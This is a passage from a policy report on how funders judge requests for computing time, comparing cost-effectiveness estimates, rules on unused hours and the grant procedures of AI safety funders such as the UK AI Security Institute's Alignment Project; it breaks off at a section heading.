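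### What an applicant can credibly claim

An applicant with less data than Anthropic shouldn't promise a precise research speed-up. It can claim a parallel speed-up if it has measured one with the real program, at or near the number of processors it is requesting. For the research speed-up, it can give a range and explain how it estimated it.

The best source for estimating the speed-up is a log of the team's last project, recording when each experiment was ready, when it started and finished, and when someone first looked at the results. Suppose the log shows that the team spent between 45% and 60% of the project unable to continue without compute, and tests suggest that the grant would make those periods four to five times shorter. The project would then take about six to eight months instead of 12, a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.9 times. Eight months is the safer figure for planning, with the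 time for the application added.

A reviewer can test such a claim by changing the share of time assumed to be spent waiting for compute. At 20%, the same grant would give a speed-up of at most 1.2, so a log with little evidence of waiting leaves the claim poorly supported. A team that promises results ten times sooner is claiming that everything except waiting for compute takes at most a tenth of its time. That is possible for a single long training run with the analysis already written, but few research projects are like that. The time saved also has to justify the compute, and finishing a minor result six months early may not justify a million GPU-hours.

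## Cost-effectiveness and checks on use

Even a grant that speeds up good research is a poor use of the hours if another team would have achieved more with them. For a project that either succeeds or fails, the formula for cost-effectiveness is:

cost-effectiveness = (chance of success with the grant − chance without it) × value of success ÷ cost

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2.50, although real prices vary with the chip and the contract. One team requests 100,000 hours, worth $250,000, and has a 10% chance of success. Another requests 10,000 hours, worth $25,000, and has a 3% chance. Neither could succeed without the grant, and both successes would be equally valuable. A million dollars spent on requests like the first would produce 0.4 successes on average, compared with 1.2 for requests like the second. The larger request yields a third as much per dollar, even though it is more than three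 times as likely to succeed.

The hourly price doesn't affect this ranking, because doubling it would halve both figures. Other changes can reverse the ranking, as the table shows. The figures are expected value per million dollars, counting a success by the smaller project as 1.

| Situation | 10,000-hour request | 100,000-hour request |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Success in the larger project is worth four times as much | 1.2 | 1.6 |
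| The smaller team has a 2.4% chance of success even without the grant | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| Each project also needs $150,000 in salaries | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Including salaries can change the comparison, because they are the same for both projects here while compute costs differ tenfold. The larger request is more cost-effective once salaries pass about $71,000 per project. This is realistic, since people often cost more than machines. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) puts the public cost of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer, at £99.6 million and that of the research grants supporting the work at £411.9 million. A programme that gives compute to teams with secure funding can reasonably leave salaries out, but a foundation that pays for both compute and salaries should include them.

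The chance of success is the weakest part of the calculation. If the smaller team's real chance is 0.9% instead of 3%, the larger request ranks higher, and few reviewers could tell those two chances apart. Past results are a limited guide, because even among 100 projects that each have a 3% chance, the probability that at most one succeeds is nearly one in five. Reviewers should therefore try several plausible values and distrust a ranking that changes easily.

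### Marginal returns and opportunity cost

The example assumes each request is either granted in full or rejected. Suppose the larger team would have a 6% chance of success with its first 20,000 hours and reach 10% only with all 100,000. The full request returns an average of one percentage point per 10,000 hours, but the first 20,000 hours return three points per 10,000, as much as the smaller request, and the last 80,000 return only half a point. This marginal return, the gain from the additional hours alone, is the one to use when deciding how much to award. A request for a single training run that needs all its hours can't be divided this way.

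The price of an hour can also differ from its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) estimates a price when it puts a monetary value on its awards, but the opportunity cost depends on who else is waiting. If the best rejected projects each had a 2% chance of success with 10,000 hours, giving 100,000 hours to the larger team displaces ten of them, and the programme gives up 0.2 expected successes to gain 0.1. If the hours would otherwise go unused, the same award costs little beyond electricity and support, and is probably worth making.

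Within one programme, granting time on one machine can displace much more work than granting it on another. DiRAC provides computing for UK researchers in theoretical physics and astronomy. According to Basden's *Optimising RAC and system usage*, first-year requests in one round came to 2.35 times the supply of ordinary processors but only 1.12 times the supply of GPUs. A GPU-hour would have cost more to rent, yet DiRAC could grant almost every GPU request. It therefore had good reason to help teams adapt their programs to GPUs, and it offered them software engineers for that work.

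### Returns from public supercomputers

Governments have commissioned cost-effectiveness estimates for whole computing programmes. The most quoted UK figure is £6.50 to £19.50 in benefits for each £1 of public money, from London Economics' *The impact of EPSRC's investments in High Performance Computing infrastructure* (2019). EPSRC is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder. The consultants compared the benefits with £465.9 million of public spending on two successive national machines, several regional centres and research grants to their users.

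| Benefit | Low estimate, £ million | High estimate, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the research on output in the wider economy | 1,808 | 5,838 |
| Output from companies that used the machines | 907 | 2,858 |
| Commercial computing charges that academics avoided | 213 | 213 |
| Training and skills | 101 | 190 |
| Total | 3,029 | 9,099 |

For the largest item, the consultants multiplied research funding by an estimate of how much private output each pound of public research produces. They then took 70% of the result, because the median user said 70% of their research would be impossible without these machines. The low estimate uses a multiplier of 12.7 for research council funding. That multiplier comes from a 2010 statistical study of British productivity by Jonathan Haskel and Gavin Wallis, which covered all fields of research, whether or not they used supercomputers. For other university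 research, the multiplier is 0.2.

The high estimate uses a figure of 30, from a study of seven European supercomputing projects. All seven were success stories, and London Economics acknowledges that this probably inflates the figure. A £1 million research council grant therefore counts as £8.9 million of benefit in the low estimate and £21 million in the high one.

The company figures rest on even weaker evidence. The high estimate assumes that using the machines raises a company's profits by 1.7% a year. That percentage combines the answer of the one survey respondent who gave a figure, a rise of about 25% over five years, with the 38% of respondents who reported any increase in sales or profits. For ARCHER, ARCHER2's predecessor, 38 large companies account for over 90% of the estimated gain, because the consultants applied the percentage to the average profits of FTSE 100 companies.

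A programme can't use this method to rank requests, because it assigns the same benefit to every £1 million grant from a research council, whether the project led to a new drug or failed, and whether the team used 10,000 hours or 10 million. The comparison is also wrong for a single request. London Economics compared the programme with having no EPSRC machines, but a programme that rejects one team still has its machine and can give the hours to another.

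The rejected team may also find hours elsewhere. In the ARCHER2 survey, users estimated that they could do an average of 40% of their work on other systems, and around 70% said they would be likely to use other public machines for that part. Herr doubts that the other machines could handle all of ARCHER2's users at once. But they could often take one more team, so ARCHER2's average value may greatly overstate what is lost when one team is refused. Users may also have overstated their dependence on ARCHER2, since they benefit if the government keeps paying for such machines.

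The ARCHER2 evaluation estimates a marginal return, but for a whole machine. Herr estimates £8.30 of benefit per £1 of public money compared with having no national machine of this kind (90% range £4.60 to £24.10), and £9.50 per additional £1 compared with keeping the old ARCHER running. The second figure is the relevant one for a government deciding whether to upgrade, although ARCHER might have been too old to keep running. Wider effects of academic research make up 87% of the estimated benefits, so the result depends mainly on how the consultants valued them.

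The Met Office, the UK's weather service, reports a ratio of 9 to 1 for its £1.2 billion supercomputing programme. Government and industry experts helped it model the value of more accurate forecasts to those who act on them. It estimates the programme's net value to society at £13.74 billion, with a 25% adjustment for optimism. Dividing that by £1.2 billion gives more than 11, so the ratio of 9 must come from a different calculation, which the published summary doesn't show. The ratio compares the programme with doing nothing, as the first EPSRC ratio does.

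At an earlier stage, the Met Office compared more realistic options. A like-for-like replacement had a ratio of 3.67, while a ten-year programme with much larger machines had 7.69. This comparison was useful for choosing a machine, but it would not help a committee choose between two interpretability projects, because their results have no agreed price and nothing like a daily forecast to check them against.

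### Reserved hours and useful work

Ranking requests by results would require records of what past allocations produced. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) examined how far British programmes are from having such records. Between February and June 2026, the researchers interviewed people at seven organisations, including DiRAC, the national supercomputing centre in Edinburgh and the government department responsible for public AI computing. They also surveyed ten people. Six ran or supported computing systems and four came from funders, policy bodies and institutions, so the survey is poor evidence of what ordinary users think.

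Programme staff want to know a machine's utilisation, the share of it doing useful calculation, but allocation records measure occupancy, the share that users have reserved. If a researcher reserves a server with four GPUs for 24 hours but runs a calculation on only one of them for 12 hours, the records show 96 GPU-hours, of which only 12 were used. Interactive sessions cause a lot of this idle time, because the machine has to stay reserved while the researcher reads the output and decides what to try next.

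Zachariadis and colleagues propose reporting utilisation divided by occupancy. If 90% of a machine's capacity were reserved and 45% were doing useful calculation, the figure would be 50%. They estimate that this would cost about £50,000, plus £140,000 for a common data-collection standard across the UK's systems. The total is about 0.2% of the lifetime cost of ARCHER2, so the measure wouldn't have to recover many wasted hours to pay for itself.

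A programme could raise the share of its machine in use and get less science from it, as the researchers showed in a simulation. They gave each of 500 jobs a deadline and a scientific value, for a total value of 2,388 units. Three simple scheduling rules kept about 82% of the machine busy, but finished only around 340 jobs on time and delivered about two-thirds of the value. A schedule built with full knowledge of every job kept only 61% of the machine busy and finished all 500 on time. Jobs waited nearly twice as long on average under this schedule, because it delayed those with distant deadlines. The values were artificial and no real scheduler knows the future, so the size of the gap means little.

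The simulations have other limits. No UK centre could supply job records on workable terms within the project's schedule, so the researchers used a year of records from Anvil, a machine at Purdue University. Replaying those jobs filled only about a quarter of the simulated machine, and every scheduling rule performed almost equally well. The researchers then generated artificial jobs that resembled the real ones to create competition for the machine. They also report results from single runs, so small differences between rules could be due to chance.

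### Rules on unused hours

Programmes can tell whether a team is using its allocation, and many take back unused hours. DiRAC's credits expire every quarter. If a project uses less than 80% of its quarterly allocation, or less than 50% for a small project, the team gets an email asking why. After two such quarters in a row without a valid reason, the case goes to the allocation committee, which can take it into account in future awards.

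The US ALCC programme has introduced automatic cuts for the year that began in July 2026. The Department of Energy's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets these amounts:

| Date | Share of allocation used | Share of unused hours removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Less than 10% | 25% |
| 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
| 1 March 2027 | Less than 25% | 50% |
| 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |

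A team working at an even pace would have used about a third of its hours by the first date and two-thirds by the second, so the thresholds leave room for a slow start. Project leaders get a reminder two weeks before each cut and can request an exemption. The Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* says the hours that are cut go to other projects.

The case for such rules is strong because unused computing time can't be stored. Suppose a centre can supply 100,000 hours a quarter and allocates them all, but its users leave 30,000 unused. If they could carry these over, they would have a claim to 130,000 hours in the next quarter, when the centre could still supply only 100,000. Teams that had kept to their plans would have to wait behind teams that hadn't. Taking unused hours back early also gives other teams time to use them, which letting them expire at the end of the year doesn't.

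"Use it or lose it" can also reward waste. An ALCC project with a million node-hours that has used 24% by the end of October will lose 15% of the remaining 760,000, or 114,000 node-hours. If the team first runs a pointless job that uses slightly more than 10,000, it passes the 25% mark and loses nothing, leaving it almost 750,000 node-hours instead of 646,000. The pointless job also uses electricity. At DiRAC, electricity accounts for about £2 million of the £5.5 million annual operating budget, according to Zachariadis and colleagues.

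It is unclear how often teams run unnecessary jobs to protect their usage record. Basden describes a plan to let DiRAC projects carry over half their unused hours, partly to avoid an end-of-quarter rush and "needless jobs". But he also reports a trial in which DiRAC contacted projects heading for heavy under-use and offered to take hours back without penalty. Most project leaders ignored the offer and went on to use too little. They evidently didn't use up their hours just to protect their record, so neglect may be a bigger problem than deliberate waste. A few did return hours, and DiRAC considered the trial a success.

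These rules are hardest on projects that need most of their compute late. The safety study described earlier, which tests methods for detecting a flaw in small models before moving to large ones, uses 1,100 of its 6,200 GPU-hours in the first two steps. If the team had completed only those steps by 1 November, ALCC's rule would remove 765 of the remaining 5,100 GPU-hours, leaving enough to test five large models instead of six. If the team were still analysing its results on 1 March, a second cut would leave enough for only two. To avoid these cuts, the team would have to request an exemption, even though it was following its original plan.

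A better rule compares each project's usage with its own plan. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* describes such a system at a US energy laboratory, where quarterly cuts depend on how far a project has fallen behind its plan. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* describes a similar scheme for 2024, using the forecasts teams gave in their applications. The strictest approach is LCRC's *Allocation Expiration Policy*, under which all unused project time on Argonne's LCRC clusters is removed each quarter. That rule may be acceptable for routine work on smaller clusters, but it would be a bad fit for a team waiting to start one large training run.

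Sigma2's *Guidelines for Resource Allocation on the National E-infrastructure* also require projects in Norway to register all publications that result from their computing time. Missing reports can lead to a smaller allocation, and a project that has used the machines for three years or more without registering a publication gets no further time. It can apply for an exemption if it has produced other reasonable output, such as master's theses, or can explain what prevented publication. Teams can't carry over unused hours, and those that use far less than expected may have their allocation cut or moved to a lower priority.

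Requiring one publication in three years is a low bar, so the rule mainly catches inactive projects and teams that don't report. A higher requirement would encourage teams to split their results into more papers and avoid risky questions. It would also suit safety research poorly, because a valuable result may be that a method failed, or may be too dangerous to publish.

### Whether scores or hours predict results

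There is little evidence on whether compute proposals with higher review scores produce better results, or on how much each additional block of hours achieves. Zachariadis and colleagues quote one facility director who considers the amount of science "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used". This is one experienced person's opinion, but it makes sense, because an hour of simulation may produce a paper in one field while another needs a million hours.

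The best studies of review scores concern research grants. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, those with scores one standard deviation worse had 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The relationship persisted after accounting for the applicants' earlier records. A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data for projects reviewers had ranked in the top 20% and found that scores within this group predicted productivity poorly.

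If the same is true of compute, a programme that has to reject good proposals could give more weight to cost and need when scores are close.

Compute hours are even harder to link to results, because strong teams tend to attract both compute and citations. By the time of Herr's evaluation, ARCHER2 had contributed to more than 2,100 identifiable publications, averaging 12.8 citations each. Dividing the machine's projected cost by the number of publications gives about £47,000 per paper, a figure that will fall as more papers appear. Using cost per paper as a target for individual projects would favour fields that publish many short papers.

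Programmes already hold some of the data for a better test. DiRAC bases 80% of a proposal's score on science and 20% on the technical plan, and it tracks each project's usage. It could check whether low technical scores predict unused computing hours and whether high science scores predict influential papers. Norway could compare hours with registered publications within each field. These comparisons would not isolate the effect of the hours, because programmes often give more hours to stronger proposals. A programme could isolate that effect by taking proposals with nearly equal scores, randomly giving some their full request and others half, and comparing the results a few years later.

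## How safety funders judge requests for compute

Few funders that aim to reduce the risks from AI own a supercomputer. Most give teams money or cloud credits. Their reviewers focus mainly on whether the project would make AI safer, and much less on how well the team's code runs.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A coalition of governments, charities and companies funds the programme. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) were members from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later.

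The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes two stages, which work as follows:

1. A team sends an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and method, 500 on results and timing, and 200 on the budget. It also lists up to five relevant pieces of earlier work.
2. AISI checks that the team is eligible, and its researchers decide which proposals to shortlist.
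3. Each shortlisted team works with a research sponsor, an AISI expert who helps it improve the proposal over three or four weeks.
4. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the full application, and each funder in the coalition may also score it by its own criteria.

Five criteria apply to the expression of interest:

- Relevance means that the project addresses the programme's research priorities.
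- Feasibility means that the method, timetable and budget are realistic.
- Innovation means that the project goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
- Actionability means that the project has tangible outputs and a way for someone to use them.
- Capacity means that the team and the resources it requests are likely to deliver the results.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that a proposal must pass all five. It also describes the assessment of expressions of interest as holistic and gives no scale or pass mark, so applicants can't tell how good an idea has to be before reviewers will overlook an underdeveloped plan for using it.

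The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. So at most 13% of applicants made the shortlist, but 59% of those who did got a grant. The overall success rate was under 8%, compared with 53% at INCITE for 2026.

AISI therefore did most of its selecting in the first stage, which it had planned to complete in a week. If each application took half an hour to read and judge, 800 applications would take 400 hours, or a week of full-time work for ten people.

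The exact amount the 60 teams received is unclear. The announcement gives £27 million as the total funding available, but *The Alignment Project*, a later web page from the UK AI Security Institute, says over £27 million was awarded in the first round. If the later page is right, the average grant was about £450,000.

The winners' compute needs must differ widely. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and their work may need hardly any compute. A Stanford team has to train models because it will test a new training method "at meaningful scale". AISI designs a separate package of cash, compute credits and expert advice for each project. Teams can also request dedicated hardware if their work needs it for security or safety reasons.

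AISI tells applicants that a large request won't hurt their chances as long as they justify it fully. This conflicts with cost-effectiveness. A grant of £1 million could instead fund 20 grants of £50,000, so the large project should be expected to achieve about as much as the best 20 small projects combined that would go unfunded because of it.

Follow-on funding can also be uncertain. When AISI announced the programme's awards, it expected to open another round in the summer. It now says on its web page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A team that had planned to follow a small first project with a larger one would have to find another funder.

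### Foundations, companies and small grants

Private funders use simpler procedures. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a US foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas and marks those the foundation most wants to fund and those where it will be hardest to convince. Applicants first had to write only 300 words. One type of grant covered only research expenses, including cloud computing and access to companies' models, and the foundation expected to decide some of these grants faster than the rest.

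Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that supports ambitious science and technology, includes two unusual criteria in its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025). One is the project's effect on existential risk, the danger that AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The other is whether the project can make meaningful progress before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Foresight assumes that AGI may arrive soon, and gives priority to projects with concrete results in one to three years.

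Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, which has a deadline of 31 October 2026, keeps these criteria. Foresight now also favours teams that automate their work with AI instead of hiring more people, which may shift budgets from salaries to compute. Successful applicants can get time on Foresight's private clusters as well as money.

Thinking Machines Lab, a US AI company, opened its own safety grants in August 2026. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to teams that study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Applicants send a one-page summary and their CVs. According to the company's *Safety Research Grants*, reviewers look at relevance, feasibility, the simplicity and generality of the method, and construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers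 claim.

Construct validity is a particularly good criterion for judging safety research. Suppose a team claims to measure whether models lie, but the models give wrong answers mainly because they misunderstand the questions. More compute would give the team a more precise measurement of the wrong thing, and its program would still pass a technical assessment.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, considers only researchers whom established experts nominate. Its *Grantmaking* explains that the organization has too few people to evaluate open applications but plans to launch public calls.

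BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes the smallest grants. Under its *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants in one course can expect $50 to $100 for first experiments and up to $500 once they have promising results. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is 20 to 40 hours at first and up to 200 later. Applicants need only a rough cost estimate, and BlueDot recommends using a language model to produce it.

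BlueDot Impact has greatly expanded this kind of funding. *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 grants averaging about $650, mostly for compute and model access. By November 2026, BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* listed 1,362 grants totaling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200, and the maximum grant had risen to $20,000.

| Funder | Usual size | First application | Compute support | Planned time to decision |
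|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Up to 1,200 words on the project and budget | Cash or credits | 8 to 10 weeks from the deadline |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | 300 words | Cash | 2 weeks, then about 2 months after a full proposal |
| Foresight Institute, 2026 call | $30,000 to $100,000 | Online form | Cash or time on private clusters | About 3 months from the deadline |
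| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 | One-page summary and CVs | Credits for its own service | 1 week from the deadline |
| BlueDot Impact | Up to $20,000 | About 15 minutes' work | Cash | About 5 days |

### Safety as a priority in public programmes

A government can also support safety research by giving it priority on public machines. The NAIRR Pilot did this in its first call, in early 2024, which prioritised safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It announced the first 35 projects that May. The rest of the review resembled that of any other compute programme, and applicants still had to estimate how many hours they needed and show that they could use the machines.

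By 2026 that priority had shrunk to part of a focus area on AI for scientific discovery. A safety funder is less likely to change direction like this because it exists to fund safety work, but it can run out of money or close a programme.

In China, private foundations have a much smaller role, and safety researchers depend mainly on state research programmes, universities and companies. Several city governments have issued computing vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting processors. These vouchers are mostly industrial support, and companies qualify based on their type of business and their rental contract. The vouchers could make a safety experiment cheaper, but they don't favour safety research over other uses.

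### Risk, urgency and what would happen anyway

Like supercomputing panels, safety funders consider whether research is important, but they also want to know how it would lead to safer AI. They often call this explanation a theory of change. For example, a team might plan to develop a way to detect deception, test it on several published models, and give the code to companies that could run it before releasing a new model. Each step can fail. If the method works only with access to a model's parameters, outside testers who can only send the model questions can't use it.

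AISI asked shortlisted teams to work with its staff on their theory of change. A supercomputing panel normally judges the proposal it receives, and the team sees the criticism afterwards. AISI's approach probably helps researchers from other fields, who may have a useful method but little idea of who would use it. The drawback of asking for a theory of change is that people who tell a plausible story well may do better than people with a good experiment. Early theoretical research is especially hard to connect to a reduction in risk, even when it later proves important.

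Urgency can change which of two projects looks better. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of success and takes a year, while another has a 15% chance and takes four years. If a result has a 90% chance of still being useful after one year but only a 50% chance after four, the faster project has a 9% chance of producing something useful and the slower one 7.5%. If the chance of still being useful after four years is 80% instead, the slower project's figure rises to 12%, making it the better choice.

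Foresight's criterion therefore depends on a forecast on which experts disagree widely. A funder could spread the risk by also supporting projects that pay off only if AGI comes later. AISI does this and says it has no preference between immediate and long-term effects. Foresight also encourages speculative projects, which is hard to reconcile with its demand for concrete milestones within three years. Still, a team can satisfy both if it can test its unlikely idea quickly and cheaply.

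Funders also consider what would happen without the grant. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes an earlier programme, the Challenge Fund, which sought research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". BlueDot Impact looks for a specific cost that is holding the work back. Its *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* explains that it aimed its first small grants at people who could not otherwise reasonably afford what they needed.

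This goes further than the British compute calls that asked whether a shortage of compute was limiting a team's research. A team may be short of compute today and still have another grant on the way. The Alignment Project requires applicants to declare other funding and explain why they need its help, so reviewers have something to check. But applicants have a reason to claim that their project could not go ahead without the grant, and a small funder can rarely prove otherwise.

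Thinking Machines has a lower bar. It invites any safety project that more credits could speed up, so a project that would finish anyway could qualify. Such a grant can still be worthwhile, but only because the result would come sooner.

### Missing scaling tests and detailed hours

None of these funders' published criteria requires a scaling test. In the Alignment Project's first stage, teams have 200 words to explain their budget, including salaries and travel as well as compute. They give a full breakdown of costs later, and the research sponsor helps them match it to the research. Unlike INCITE, AISI doesn't separately assess how well a team's code performs.

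For small grants, it is sensible not to check compute estimates closely. A $500 grant pays for 200 GPU-hours at most, and three hours of a reviewer's time could easily cost more than any error in the estimate. Even for a $50,000 grant, or 20,000 GPU-hours, an estimate that is 30% too high ties up $15,000. An INCITE award is worth several million dollars, so the same percentage error could waste a hundred times as much.

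Teams that rent processors with cash also have a reason to avoid waste. If they finish early, the funder may let them spend the leftover money on another experiment. A team with free hours on a public machine can't exchange them for anything else.

A proper estimate is much easier to justify when a project spends several hundred thousand pounds on training. A funder could set a threshold, say £100,000 of compute, above which teams must measure their program's speed on the hardware they plan to rent. In the example from the section on readiness, the smallest useful test runs take a few hundred GPU-hours, so they would cost roughly $1,000. AISI's sponsors could review the results during the three or four weeks they already spend with each team.

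The budget rules can also make estimates worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lists contingency costs among those a grant won't cover, whereas the NAIRR Pilot tells applicants to include them. An Alignment Project team that expects to repeat some runs should therefore list the repeats as planned work, with a reason for each, because a general allowance might be ineligible.

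Safety funders seldom calculate cost-effectiveness for each request either. In a discussion of the *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a manager at this charitable fund describes making rough calculations for whole classes of grants, such as those to independent researchers. Individual decisions then rely mostly on rules of thumb. This saves time, and the inputs for a single project would be guesses. But compute costs vary so much that a single figure for independent researchers could be badly misleading when one needs a laptop and another needs 50,000 GPU-hours.

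### Cash, credits or a machine

Cash is the most flexible form of support, but how much compute it buys depends on the rental price. With $50,000, a team can rent 20,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour or 12,500 at $4.

The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. A university can cover a large cloud bill until the money arrives, but a two-person non-profit may not be able to. AISI can make one advance payment in exceptional cases. Credits would also solve the problem, because the team never receives the bill.

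If a cloud company has idle processors, giving $50,000 of credits may cost it far less than giving $50,000 in cash, so it can afford to support more teams. Credits are also less likely to be misused, because they can only pay for the supplier's services.

The main objection to credits is that the supplier's products limit the research. A team with Tinker credits can use them only on the models that Tinker supports. If it needs a different model halfway through, or a kind of access that the service doesn't provide, its remaining credits may be useless. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), unused credits expire after 12 months, so a project that needs most of its compute late risks losing some. The company also won't pay university overheads, so a university that insists on charging them has to find the money elsewhere.

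The company has offered cash for other work. Its 2026 call for research on making models interact with people in real time offered $100,000 plus $25,000 in credits, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants. The company's safety programme offers no cash that a team could use to hire someone.

AI companies also run fellowships and researcher access schemes that provide credits for their own models. These are useful for testing those models but much less useful for comparing companies, since a team would need similar access from each one.

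Foresight Institute objects to all rented compute. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* warns that researchers who depend on outside providers risk price rises, data exposure and loss of access, and claims that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute. Foresight therefore also funds people to build their own small clusters.

Whether a cluster saves money depends on how busy it is. Suppose three H100s cost $90,000, including their share of the server. Running all year, they supply about 26,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $66,000 to rent at the price above. Buying them therefore becomes cheaper than renting after about 16 months, ignoring electricity and repairs. If they are busy only 30% of the time, it takes four and a half years, by which time newer chips will probably be much faster. A shared cluster makes more sense, because one group can use the processors while another reads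 its results. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has run one for safety researchers.

The Alignment Project's rules favour renting compute over buying it. They exclude long-term capital spending, and a team that buys small equipment must subtract its expected value at the end of the project. This is reasonable for projects that AISI expects to last four to six months, but the researchers have to start again with a new provider or a new grant when the project ends.

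### Small circles of assessors

Safety research is a young field, so the people qualified to judge it often know the applicants or share their views. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. FAR.AI depends on nominations, and BlueDot is more likely to fund people from its own courses and community. Foresight requires successful applicants to confirm their connections to the institute, possibly to check for conflicts of interest, but doesn't explain how it uses the information.

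Safety funders don't always judge requests independently of each other. FAR.AI's grants, for example, come from $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it. FAR.AI's experts may nominate people whom Open Philanthropy would have missed, but this doesn't help a researcher outside both networks.

Funders defend a narrow search mainly by saying that good evaluators are scarce and that a careless search would be worse. They have also tried to bring in outsiders. Open Philanthropy encouraged researchers to send a 300-word submission even if they had barely thought about its topics. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately chose areas that it thinks the safety community underrates, according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, and divided its research questions by discipline so that economists or mathematicians could find the ones in their field.

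Applications came from 42 countries, which suggests that this worked, at least in attracting people. But AISI warns that applicants without evidence of successful work in the field are less likely to be approved, so career changers still face a higher barrier. BlueDot's small grants can help them get that evidence.

A funder could test for this bias with a small blind review. AISI, for example, rejected about 700 expressions of interest at the first stage. It could mix 50 of them with some it shortlisted and give them to experts from outside its usual circle, without telling them which were which. If these experts rated many of the rejected proposals as highly as the shortlisted ones, AISI would have reason to widen its pool of reviewers.

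### When AI companies pay

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million. Anthropic is also a funder. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that AWS and Anthropic would supply dedicated compute and that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, sits on the advisory board. These companies could gain or lose from the results, and they might prefer research that improves their products to research showing that those products should not be on sale.

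AISI separates the people who help an applicant from those who make the final assessment, so sponsors can't sit on the final panel. It also considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another member of the coalition, has a stricter rule for its own programmes. A programme director with a conflict must step aside and gets no access to the proposal, and another director leads the evaluation (ARIA, 2024).

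Excluding sponsors from the panel prevents them from favouring teams they have coached. It does less to prevent favouritism at the first stage, when AISI's research sponsors review the expressions of interest and most applicants drop out. Each funder can also still apply its own criteria at the end. If a team wants to show that one company's safeguards fail, that company could decline to fund the project without breaking the published rules, but another member of the coalition could still pay for it. Having many funders therefore helps protect such projects, particularly when some of the funders are governments.

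The AI Safety Fund puts more distance between the companies and the funding decisions. AI developers and charities contributed more than $10 million to it. An independent administrator, Meridian Prime, runs the fund, according to *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. An administrator can refuse to let a donor choose individual projects, but it still needs donors for the next round and may avoid offending them even if no one asks it to.

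A company that funds research on its own has much more control. Thinking Machines claims no ownership of the work and encourages publication under an open licence, but teams need its written approval before they publish anything that is based on its materials or mentions the company. The terms set no deadline for the company to answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing. They also give it a permanent right to use the work for almost any purpose, including training its models.

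Some advance review is reasonable, since a paper might reveal how to remove a model's safeguards before the company can respond. A fixed review period, such as 60 days, would give the company time to respond without giving it a veto over publication. Any separate agreement between the company and the research team overrides the standard terms, so a team that expects unwelcome results should negotiate one before accepting the credits.

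## How the value of safety research is measured

Nobody can directly observe how much a compute grant reduces the risk from AI. For a grant to reduce risk, an experiment has to use the compute and produce a finding, developers have to adopt the finding, and its use has to make harm less likely. Each of the usual measures covers only some of these steps.

| Measure | Part of the chain it covers | What it leaves unmeasured |
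|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours used | Compute to experiment | Whether anyone learned anything |
| Papers and citations | Finding | Whether the finding is right, and whether developers use it |
| Performance gap recovered | Finding, for one kind of problem | Whether the method works on other models and tasks |
| Correlation with general capability | Whether a finding concerns safety at all | Whether the benchmark matters for real risks |
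| Failures removed from a model | Finding, and some of the way to adoption | Failures that have no test, and harm in actual use |
| Expert estimates | Any link, including reduced risk | Whether the experts are right |

### Papers and citations

Papers are easy to count, and they show at least that a project produced something its authors thought worth publishing, but their number is a poor guide to how much the work matters. Teams can gain by splitting their results, since three papers with 15 citations each count for more than one paper with 30 that reports an equally good finding. A paper also scores well on citations if many others cite it only to refute it.

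Counting papers and citations is even harder in safety research, because a company's staff can adopt a method without citing it and it is often unclear which papers count as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes work that passes as safety research mainly because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. It also points out that researchers applying for grants have a reason to present capability work as safety work. A funder that counts safety papers gives researchers another reason to do this.

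### Performance gap recovered

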